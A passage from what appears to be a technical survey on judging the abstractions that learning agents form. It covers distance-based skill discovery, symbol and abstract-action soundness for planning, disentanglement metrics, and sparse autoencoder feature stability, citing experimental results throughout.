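Distance-based methods respond to the problem of tiny differences by making the size of a difference count. The best known is METRA, by Park, Rybkin and Levine. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain that it replaces mutual information with a dependence measure based on the Wasserstein distance, the same kind of distance that appears in the bisimulation metric. In practice, METRA learns a map φ from states to points in a small space, and each skill is a direction z in that space. The objective is

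$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le 1$$

The condition lets φ change by at most 1 between any two states one step apart. At each step, the agent receives a reward for how far it moves in the direction z. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. A skill can therefore no longer get a high reward by stopping at a barely different point. If it ends one step from its start, it can get at most 1, while a skill that ends 50 steps away can get up to 50.

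This seems to help with later tasks. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026), METRA on its own succeeded more often than DIAYN at closing a box with a robot arm (81% against 59%) and at pushing a coffee cup (76% against 62%). When the two methods supplied the starting skills for the paper's agent, METRA's skills still did better, but the gaps were smaller (94% against 79% for the box, and 89% against 82% for the cup). On a running task, the differences were within the noise.

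But rewarding distance favours large movements over the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. METRA can also learn redundant skills. Chang and colleagues found clusters of skills that differed only slightly in direction, and got wider coverage by building the environment's rotations and reflections into the method.

### Diversity depends on what counts as similar

METRA measures distance in time steps, while other methods use how hard a change is to bring about, or how differently language would describe two states. Each choice gives a different meaning to "diverse". Lintunen makes the choice explicit with the Vendi Score, a measure inspired by ecology. A user supplies a function that rates the similarity of any two skills, with 1 meaning identical. For n skills, these ratings form a matrix K, and the score is

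$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. The result is an effective number of different skills. It is 1 if all the skills are identical and n if they have nothing in common. In one test, Lintunen measured similarity by how much the skills' visited regions overlapped. Eight random skills scored 2.6, and eight skills trained with a mutual-information objective scored 7.6.

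The same skills can get very different scores under different similarity functions. Suppose one skill walks 1 metre north and another walks 10 metres north. If similarity depends only on direction, the two are identical and the score is 1. If it depends on where they stop, the score can be close to 2. Lintunen also used the score as a training reward. One similarity function produced skills that went in different directions, and another produced skills that differed in how widely they spread. A high diversity score is therefore informative only if its similarity function reflects differences that matter for later tasks.

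### High coverage, poor results

Researchers often report coverage instead, the number of different places the skills reach. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured both coverage and success in later tasks. They divided the ground into squares, ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted the squares visited. They then froze the skills and trained a controller to reach goals by choosing among them. The table gives success rates for two simulated robots, averaged over four runs. GenDa is their method, and METRA and CSF are earlier distance-based methods.

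| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, easy maze | 34% | 19% | 78% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Quadruped, easy maze | 14% | 2% | 33% |
| Quadruped, hard maze | 0% | 0% | 13% |

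METRA's quadruped did slightly better than GenDa's from a fixed start, but its success rate fell from 81% to 4% when the starting point varied. The robot had always started from the same spot while learning its skills, and the skills depended on its absolute position. From another spot, the same skill produced a different movement. GenDa largely removes position from the skills' inputs and keeps information about the robot's own body.

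When Park and colleagues removed this component from GenDa, the quadruped still covered a lot of ground but struggled from random starts. In a version that learned from images, the skills scored 335 without the component and 331 with it, apparently on the same count of squares. A large difference appeared only when the researchers replaced the background with solid colours that the robot had never seen. The score then fell to 137 without the component and 268 with it.

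None of these scores includes the experience and computation used to find the skills. The humanoid practised for 10 million steps before the controller's 20,000 steps of training. With only 2 million steps of practice, it still succeeded 73% of the time from a fixed start, but only 14% of the time in the hard maze. *Discovering Temporal Structure* warns that finding skills can take more experience and computation than solving the task without them.

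## Do its invented symbols support sound plans?

Symbols can't be tested by running them, as skills can. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) therefore starts with what the symbols are for and derives them from that purpose. The agent already has a set of skills, and its symbols must let it work out whether it can carry out a given sequence of them.

In their opening example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. The robot might move around a small grid, a much larger grid, or a real room that it sees through a camera. If it has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, it can plan in all three worlds with the same four yes/no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is at the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. A more complex world makes the skills harder to build but doesn't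 change the symbols.

### Checking a plan with sets

The initiation set of a skill o, written I_o, contains the states where the skill can start. The image Im(X, o) contains every state where the agent might end up after starting the skill somewhere in the set X. An agent that starts somewhere in the set Z can be certain of executing a two-skill plan exactly when

$$Z\subseteq I_{o_1}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Im}(Z,o_1)\subseteq I_{o_2}$$

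In the door problem, we can treat each action as a skill that starts only where it works. The plan "fetch key, then open" passes the test as follows:

1. The agent starts with the door closed and no key. This leaves four possible states, because the person and the wall can each be either way.
2. *Fetch key* can start in all 16 states, so it can start in these four.
3. Afterwards the agent holds the key and the door is still closed, which again leaves four states.
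4. *Open* can start in the eight states where the agent holds the key. These include all four from step 3, so the plan always works.

In the reverse order, the plan fails at once, because *open* can't start in any of the four starting states. To compute the image in step 3, the agent drops what it knew about whichever fact the skill changes, adds the skill's result, and keeps everything else. The planner can do this with names for a few sets, such as "key held" and "door open", and no longer needs the 16 detailed states. A goal counts as a final skill that can start only where the goal is true.

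A longer plan only repeats the check, so the initiation sets and a way to compute images are sufficient for plans of any length. Konidaris and colleagues argue that they are also necessary, since any correct test must give the same answer at each step. Strictly, a test only has to give the same answers, not compute the exact images, as their distinction between sound and suitable models shows. A model is sound if it predicts exactly the right set of states after any plan, and suitable if it always predicts correctly whether the next skill can start. For example, a robot hand that moves to a button may stop slightly to the left or right of it, depending on where it started. A model that ignores this predicts the wrong set of end states, but it is still suitable if the robot can press the button from either side.

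Symbols help only when the images are simple to describe. If a skill took every state to its own arbitrary end state, the agent would need a separate rule for each starting state. The method therefore assumes that the facts a skill changes end up the same wherever the skill starts, or at least that any differences don't affect which skills can follow. "Walk through the door you are facing" breaks this assumption when the doors lead to different rooms, so the agent has to split the skill into one per door.

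### When a skill might fail

The set test rejects a plan that works 999 times out of 1,000. For uncertain skills, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets with probabilities. Each symbol now stands for a distribution over states, and each skill has a probability of being able to start in each state. The chance of being able to execute all n skills in a plan is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\int P(s\in I_{o_j})\,Z_{j-1}(s)\,ds$$

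Z₀ is the distribution over starting states, and each later Z is the distribution over states after one more skill has run, given that every skill so far could start.

Suppose the agent drops the key 10% of the time when fetching it, and the lock jams 20% of the time when the agent tries to open the door. *Open* can then start with probability 0.9, and if it does, *walk* can follow with probability 0.8. The plan "fetch key, open, walk" therefore has a 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of running to the end. The expected reward for completing a plan is the sum of the expected rewards of its skills, each averaged over the states where the agent expects to start that skill.

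### From a simulated playroom to a real robot

Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory in three settings. In each, they converted the symbols into rules that state when a skill can start and what it changes, and gave the rules to a standard planning program.

| Setting | Numbers describing a state | Skills | Skill runs used to learn the symbols | Planning time, hardest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
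| Playroom | 33 | 20 | None (sets written by hand) | 3 milliseconds |
| Treasure Game | 9 | 9 | 4,000 | 181 milliseconds |
| Physical robot | 30 | 10 | 167 | 5 milliseconds |

In the Playroom, a simulated agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker around a room of objects. Its hardest goal is to make a toy monkey cry out, which requires starting music, turning off the light and throwing a ball at a bell. The 13-skill plan for this goal works however the objects are arranged. A simple planner that used the sets directly, without symbols, took about three seconds to find a plan.

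This worked because the researchers wrote the sets themselves. When they trained classifiers to learn the sets from experience, the results were too inaccurate for planning. The hand can press a button from up to 0.05 units away, and the skill for moving it there stops within the same distance. But the learned limit for pressing the green button was about 0.046 on one side, so if the hand stopped 0.048 away on that side, this small error in one variable would make the set test reject a plan that works.

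The probabilistic version tolerates such errors, and in the Treasure Game the agent learned all 30 of its symbols itself. They cover things like the player's height on the screen and whether a bolt is locked. The agent learned, for example, that a certain jump reaches a ledge 53% of the time. The shortest plan for getting the treasure and returning home uses 42 skills, or about 3,800 basic actions.

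The physical robot had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It couldn't open either one with the bottle in its hand, the open cupboard door blocked a light switch, and a bright light inside the cupboard blinded its sensors. Nobody programmed these constraints into the planner. To move the bottle to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler but left the bottle there, went to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the door, and only then returned for the bottle.

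Its learned rules also contained mistakes. One gave driving to the cupboard a 4% chance of flipping the light switch, because of an error in compressing the sensor data. Another gave turning off the switch a 24% chance of failing, because the learned symbols were imprecise. The theorem guarantees correct probabilities only when the distributions are correct, so an agent that learns its symbols gets estimates. The robot also relied on people, who programmed the skills, chose which ones to practise, and gave it a memory for parts of the scene it could no longer see.

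### Sound and complete abstract actions

A planner can also work with abstract actions that many different problems share. Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, look for one plan that solves a whole family of problems, such as clearing everything off a block x in any arrangement of blocks. Two features are enough for this: H, which is true when the gripper holds a block, and n, the number of blocks above x. The plan uses two abstract actions:

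- *Pick* applies when the gripper is empty and n is above 0. It makes H true and lowers n.
- *Put aside* applies when the gripper holds a block. It makes H false and leaves n unchanged.

A set of abstract actions is sound if, whenever one of them applies in a reachable state, some real action there changes the features in the same way. It is complete if every real action available in a reachable state matches an abstract action that applies there. Konidaris and colleagues use "sound" differently, requiring the predicted set of states to be exact.

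*Pick* and *put aside* are sound but not complete, because neither matches the real action of stacking another block above x. This doesn't matter when the goal is to clear x, but an agent that had to build a tower on x would find no plan. If *pick* did not require an empty gripper, the set would be unsound, because *pick* would apply even when the gripper is full and no real action can pick up another block. A planner could then produce a plan to pick up five blocks in a row, but the robot would be unable to pick up the second.

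Soundness matters more than completeness for trusting a plan. If the abstract actions are sound, every plan that solves the abstract problem also solves every real problem in the family. Incompleteness can only cause the agent to miss plans that exist.

Bonet and colleagues use a logic solver to choose features and abstract actions that are sound and complete on a sample of observed transitions. If the chosen features don't distinguish two states, any feature change possible from one must also be possible from the other. This condition resembles bisimulation, but it ignores rewards and records only whether a number rises or falls. The guarantee holds for the whole family of problems only if the sample includes every relevant situation.

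### Only the agent's own skills count

Konidaris and colleagues give the example of two robots in the same room. One has skills that take it to the middle of each wall, so it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". The other follows the walls and stops at corners and doors, so it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". Both sets of symbols are correct, but neither robot can plan to stop in the centre of the room, because none of its skills ends there.

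In the door problem, an agent whose only skills are *fetch key*, *open* and *walk* gets no symbol for the person behind the door, because none of these skills depends on the person or makes them leave. The plan "fetch key, open, walk" passes the test whether or not the agent will walk into someone. If the agent also has the *wait* skill, the method adds a symbol for "nobody behind the door", because waiting brings that about. But no other skill requires the doorway to be clear, so the planner still has no reason to include *wait* unless someone makes a clear doorway part of the goal.

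The bottle robot has a similar gap. It has no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, because the bottle can only be in the cooler, in the cupboard or in the robot's hand. The planner infers that the bottle is in the cupboard when it is in neither of the other two places. If a person took the bottle away, the symbols would be the same as if it were in the cupboard, and the robot would plan to fetch it from there.

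The guarantee also covers only fixed sequences of skills. A plan such as "try the cupboard, and if that fails, go to the cooler" needs a description of the states in which a skill cannot start, which Konidaris and colleagues leave for future work. James and colleagues' portable symbols can be reused in new places, but they still depend on the agent's skills.

### How often abstract actions are valid

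When a neural network controls the robot, an abstract action may work only some of the time. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, using a simulated robot arm that rearranges six blocks. A network turns the current scene and a set of random numbers, called a seed, into the motor commands for one complete skill. With no other input, the seed determines which skill the robot performs.

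The researchers checked how many seeds produce a valid skill and how many of the available skills the seeds reach. New random seeds produced a valid skill 57% of the time, and 2,048 of them reached every available skill. But a seed has 2,560 numbers, which is too many for a planner to search through. When the researchers compressed each seed to one of 256 codes plus four numbers, the share that produced a valid skill fell to 30%. The rarer skills, stacking and unstacking, fell from 15% of the results to 3.7%.

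The researchers compared the compressed seed with three other kinds of action: a code the system learned by comparing scenes before and after a skill, a learned code that refers to the object that moves and where it goes, and a label written by people. The validity column gives the share of runs that performed the intended skill, except for the seed, where any valid skill counted.

| Abstract action | Valid | Success, tasks needing one skill | Success, longer tasks |
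|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed seed | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| Learned code | 90% | 79% | 5% at six skills |
| Learned code for objects | 92% | 92% | Half to three quarters of the label's rate at two to five skills |
| Hand-written label | 98% | 93–96% | 93–96% up to six skills |

A high validity rate doesn't ensure good plans. If each learned code works 90% of the time, six in a row should work about 53% of the time. The robot also had extra turns to correct mistakes, which should have raised that figure, but its actual success rate was 5%. Much of the problem was that the predictive model the planner used to compare actions ranked the correct one first only 60% of the time for the learned code, compared with 98% for the label.

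The planner that used labels also had hand-written rules for when each action applies and what it changes. Without these rules, its success rate fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on task length. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues conclude that most of the planner's advantage on short tasks came from these rules rather than from the labels. But when the robot chose valid labels at random, it never succeeded, so knowing which actions are possible is not enough.

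### Operators written by a language model

In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026), an agent called TheoryCoder-2 uses GPT-4o to write operators, which are symbolic actions with preconditions and effects. GPT-4o also writes a short Python test for each symbol and a program that predicts the result of each basic move. One planner chains the operators into a plan, and another finds the basic moves that carry out each one.

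TheoryCoder-2 keeps its operators and reuses them. In BabyAI, it used 8,588 tokens on a level where it had to pick up a key and 33,116 on one where it had to unlock a door. It then used about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each of three larger levels that required both skills, compared with about 45,000 for a version that started from scratch every time. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three larger levels, more than any competing system, and every system failed on the remaining one.

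TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens across all 13 levels in the study, compared with 157,000 for a language model that planned each move directly. Direct planning used fewer tokens on the easiest levels, where reusable operators helped little.

Ahmed and colleagues found the learned operators similar to ones written by people, but say there is "no systematic way to quantitatively evaluate the quality of the abstractions". Soundness would give them a partial measure. They could take many states in which an operator applies and count those from which some sequence of moves produces its effects. Even their hand-written operators would sometimes fail this test. The one for picking up a key requires only that the agent isn't already holding it, so it also applies when the key is behind a locked door that the agent can't open.

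The Python tests can also be wrong. When the game listed doors under names such as "open_door" and "closed_door", the language model wrote tests that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the list. The tests were correct once the researchers listed each door as an object with properties for "closed" and "locked". In this case, the quality of the symbols depended on how people formatted the input.

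### Automata learned from demonstrations

ENAP, a system described by Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, starts without any named skills or symbols and learns from recordings of a robot doing a task. An encoder network turns each camera image and robot pose into a list of features, and the system groups similar lists into symbols. It then builds an automaton, a diagram of task phases with arrows showing which phase follows which. Each arrow has a rough movement attached, which another network corrects.

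On a real robot, ENAP succeeded 88% of the time at stacking Lego bricks, 94% at sorting cans and 94% at moving a clothes hanger. A much larger general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned for the comparison, succeeded 59%, 76% and 65% of the time on the same tasks. In simulation, ENAP inserted a peg into a hole 63% of the time, compared with 53% for the best competing method, but its lead at stacking cubes was within the margin of error.

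For the peg task, encoders from three networks led to three different automata. Pan and colleagues compared them on six measures, including the success rate per phase, the share of arrows that loop back to the same phase, and how different the phases look. The best-performing automaton did not have the highest or lowest score on every measure. Pan and colleagues call the definition of a good abstraction "ill-posed" because the right level of detail depends on the context, and they judge an automaton by how well the robot performs with it. But the robot's performance also depends on the encoder and the correcting network, so it can't show which automaton is best.

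ENAP checks its automaton during learning. For each test recording, it looks for at least one path through the automaton that matches the recorded symbols and movements, and adds phases if there is none. This is closer to a test of completeness than of soundness. It ensures that the automaton includes what the robot did in the recordings, but not that the robot can follow every path in the automaton. For example, a path might join the beginning of one recording to the end of another, a transition the robot has never made.

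## Do its parts match separate factors of the world?

A plan can succeed even when its symbols don't match separate factors of the world. One agent might store two bits, "door open" and "key held." Another might store "door open" and a bit that is true when exactly one of the first agent's bits is true. Both agents have the same information, but opening the door changes one bit for the first agent and both bits for the second.

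Disentanglement is the degree to which each part of a representation tracks one separate factor of variation in the world. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but that researchers share the intuition that a change in one factor should change only one part of the representation. The first agent's code has this property, unlike the second's.

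### Two scores, tried on the door

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap. For each true factor, it takes the part of the code that carries the most information about that factor and subtracts what the next most informative part carries:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

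Here v_k is one of K factors, the z_j are the parts of the code, and j_k is the most informative part for factor k. Dividing by the factor's entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues use a gap because it falls both when information about a factor is spread over several parts that each mix factors and when several parts repeat the same factor.

In the second agent's code, the "door open" bit carries 1 bit of information about the door and the other bit carries none, so the gap for the door is 1. Neither bit alone carries any information about the key. For example, when exactly one of the two facts is true, the agent holds the key half the time. So the gap for the key is 0, and the score is 0.5.

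Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, use three scores instead of one. They train a predictor for each factor and record R_ij, the importance of part i of the code for predicting factor j. The scores are:

- *Disentanglement* is 1 if a part helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. For part i it is 1 − H(P_i), where P_i contains the shares of that part's importance that go to each factor, and the logarithm has base K. The overall score weights each part by its share of the total importance, so unused parts don't count.
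- *Completeness* applies the same formula to each factor. It is 1 if a single part supplies everything the predictor uses and 0 if all parts contribute equally.
- *Informativeness* is the error of the predictions.

For the second agent, the door predictor needs only the first bit, while the key predictor needs both bits equally. Two thirds of the first bit's importance goes to the door and one third to the key, so its disentanglement is 0.08. The second bit matters only for the key, so its disentanglement is 1. The first bit has three quarters of the total importance, so the overall disentanglement is 0.31.

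| What the agent stores | Mutual information gap | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door; key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door; whether exactly one of the two is true | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Door; door again; key | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| One number from 1 to 4 for the combination; a blank | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mutual information gap gives the mixed code and the repetitive code the same score, although they have different faults. It also gives a perfect score to the last code, which puts everything in one part. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this flaw in a simple data set of reaching movements, and its experiments leave out such cases.

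All four codes are fully informative if the predictor is flexible enough, but a linear predictor can't recover the key from the second code at all. The choice of predictor can also change which method looks better. Eastwood and Williams compared image models on 200,000 pictures of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. With a linear predictor, a model called InfoGAN had a lower error than a standard variational autoencoder (0.23 against 0.37), but with a more flexible predictor its error was higher (0.13 against 0.09). *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a score for how easily a predictor can use the code, and another for the code's size.

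All these scores require a list of the true factors, which an overseer may not have for an agent that taught itself. The scores also depend on which factors the list's author chooses. If the listed factors were "door open" and "exactly one of the two is true", the second agent would get a perfect score and the first would score 0.5 on the mutual information gap.

### Why data alone can't settle it

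If the facts about the door and the key are independent and each is true half the time, then "door open" and "exactly one of the two facts is true" are also independent and each true half the time. An agent that only sees randomly chosen states of the door and key has no reason in the data to prefer one pair of facts over the other.

Locatello and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous factors. Suppose two or more independent factors, z, generate the data. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that every part of f(z) depends on every part of z, yet f(z) has the same distribution as z. A world built from f(z) can therefore produce the same data as a world built from z. A code that is disentangled for one world is entangled for the other, and a learner that sees only the data can't tell which world it is in.

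The simplest case has two factors that follow the same bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

which are again independent and follow the same bell curve, although each mixes both factors. For factors with other distributions, one can reshape each into a bell curve, rotate, and reshape the results back.

Disentanglement could still work in practice despite the theorem, since real data may have structure that happens to suit a method. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The variants add penalties meant to make these numbers independent of one another. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths,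 with 50 random seeds per strength.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The study also found no reliable way to identify good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings chosen by one score on one data set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 81% of the time when retried with a new seed on the same data set and score. When both the data set and the score changed, this fell to 55%.

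The training data can also matter. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), more varied colours raised both disentanglement and completeness in models trained to recognise shape, but lowered both in models trained to recognise colour.

### What extra assumptions buy

A representation is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling its parts. The theorem shows that independent factors can't be identified from passive observation alone, so later proofs assume something more. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds of additional data: interventions that affect few factors, pairs of related samples, several environments, and sequences over time.

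An intervention can help us choose between the two codes. An agent that opens the door sees one bit change in the first code and two in the second. If we assume that an action usually changes few factors, this favours the first code.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept such as "red" as a direction in a hidden space. Its method uses several environments: a general data set and others filtered by concept, such as one with only dark red objects. Under the paper's assumptions, n basic concepts need only n + 2 environments, whereas most earlier guarantees needed about as many as the hidden space has dimensions. For ten concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, that means 12 instead of about 1,000. The proof assumes that different hidden states never produce the same observation, and that no concept's direction is a combination of the others.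 The method recovers only the concepts that the filtering varies, so someone still has to decide what to filter by.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, instead compare classes of observations. They prove that sufficiently diverse classes can reveal the hidden concepts without assumptions about the type of concept or the form of the functions involved. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, the guarantees still hold for those.

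### Does separation help an agent?

People often argue that disentanglement should let a system learn later tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by dividing a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. On some data sets, accuracy itself rose with most of the disentanglement scores, but they couldn't tell whether this came from disentanglement or from codes that held more information.

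This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the models rarely produced well-disentangled codes, and the only task those codes were then used for was recovering the factors. The evidence for a benefit was also weak. Locatello and colleagues mention earlier successes, including DARLA, a reinforcement-learning system designed to transfer to new settings, but doubt that disentanglement caused them. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) argues that separate factors should let an agent reuse what it learns in one region of a world in similar regions, which is a reason to expect a benefit rather than a measurement of one.

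Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) test this more directly in *ConTraIRL*. Their system infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains an agent on that reward. The tasks vary in dynamics, such as friction, and in goal, such as a target speed. The agent must handle pairings of dynamics and goal that do not appear in the main training data.

One network produces a code for the dynamics and another produces a code for the goal. Training pulls two dynamics codes together if their states share dynamics and task stage, even if the goals differ, and pushes other pairs apart. It treats the goal codes the same way. The environment supplies the labels for dynamics, goal and stage, so the system doesn't discover the two factors itself.

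Gui and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict both factors from each code:

| | Predicting dynamics | Predicting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics code | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Goal code | 34.5% | 97.1% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% |

The two high figures are unsurprising, since each network receives its own factor's label as an input. The other two figures are well above chance, so each code still carries some information about the wrong factor. Gui and colleagues attribute this mainly to a training rule that allows some similarity between codes that should differ.

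In new pairings of goal and dynamics, ConTraIRL's agent earned 93–97% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. A version with a single code for both factors earned only 27–59% on the three robots where the researchers tried it. But two competing methods that don't separate the factors earned 88–92%, so the comparison with the single-code version probably overstates how much separation matters. When only the dynamics changed, ConTraIRL did no better than an earlier method with one shared code. Its advantage was larger on simulated care tasks such as feeding a person, where it succeeded 62% of the time and the best competitor 31%.

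Separate codes alone were not enough for transfer, because the agent also needed examples from the new pairing. In most experiments it received 20% of the states from one expert run in that pairing. On the HalfCheetah robot, cutting this share to 10% reduced the return from 95% to 53% of the expert's, and providing no examples reduced it to 4%.

### Splitting a network into features

An agent built on a language model has thousands of units rather than a short list of parts to score, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units.

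A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network that takes the first network's activity x at some layer, turns it into a much longer list of features f, and reconstructs x from them:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

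The function σ sets most features to zero, S measures how far f is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each active feature adds its direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it stands for.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests the hope that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

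To test completeness, researchers trained eight autoencoders on activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so it had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

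Larger autoencoders have the opposite problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, although the combined feature adds no information.

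Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the study did not include the largest autoencoders. Leask and colleagues advise choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

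### Do two runs find the same features?

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the random seed. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

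Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. As a group, however, they covered nearly the same region of the network's activity in every run, with different axes each time. This resembles the rotation in Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

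Two runs that find the same directions can still encode the same data differently. For example, if the directions are east, north and northeast, a step to the northeast can be described exactly by the northeast feature alone or by the east and north features together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They also prove that two runs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data well, features that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and the data are varied enough.

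They then added three changes to a standard autoencoder, one after another, to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows how much two runs agreed on which features were active, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. Pythia-160M is a language model and DINOv2 is an image model.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
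| Standard | 11% | 40% | 52% |
| Features can also be negative | 49% | 63% | 52% |
| Directions also closer to perpendicular | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| Encoder also works in several steps | 99.7% | 38% | 36% |

The final version nearly solves the problem on synthetic data. On both real networks, it reconstructs activity best but is less stable than the standard autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is training rather than the encoder's design.

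*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also recommends testing whether removing either feature in a pair matched by direction has the same effect on the network's output. In DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

When the true factors are known, Eastwood and Williams's scores show where the features fall short. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and scored several kinds of autoencoder on them. Disentanglement was high because most features tracked one concept, but completeness was low because a classifier generally needed about ten features to detect a concept as well as it could. Changing the feature most closely tied to a concept often altered other concepts too, so a high score did not guarantee that concepts could be controlled separately. Probes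 trained to detect a named concept usually matched it better than any single autoencoder feature, which favours probes when the overseer already knows what to look for.

Averages over thousands of features can also hide problems in the few that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they supplied more than 30%. The features that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend giving more weight to features that contribute more.

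## Would another mind find the same abstractions?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network disagree about some of its features. Those features may be accidents of training, while others reflect something in the world that any capable learner would notice. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* generalises this idea. It defines an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of differently built minds converge on approximately the same ones.

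If the hypothesis is true, an abstraction that only one agent would ever form is suspect, and people can hope to translate an agent's abstractions into their own. Researchers have developed two mathematical theories, natural latents and condensation, to try to establish when such a translation must exist.

### Two agents who make the same predictions

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is guaranteed anyway. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. The agents agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each explains them with a different latent variable. A latent Λ can meet two conditions:

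- *Mediation*: the observations are independent of each other once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
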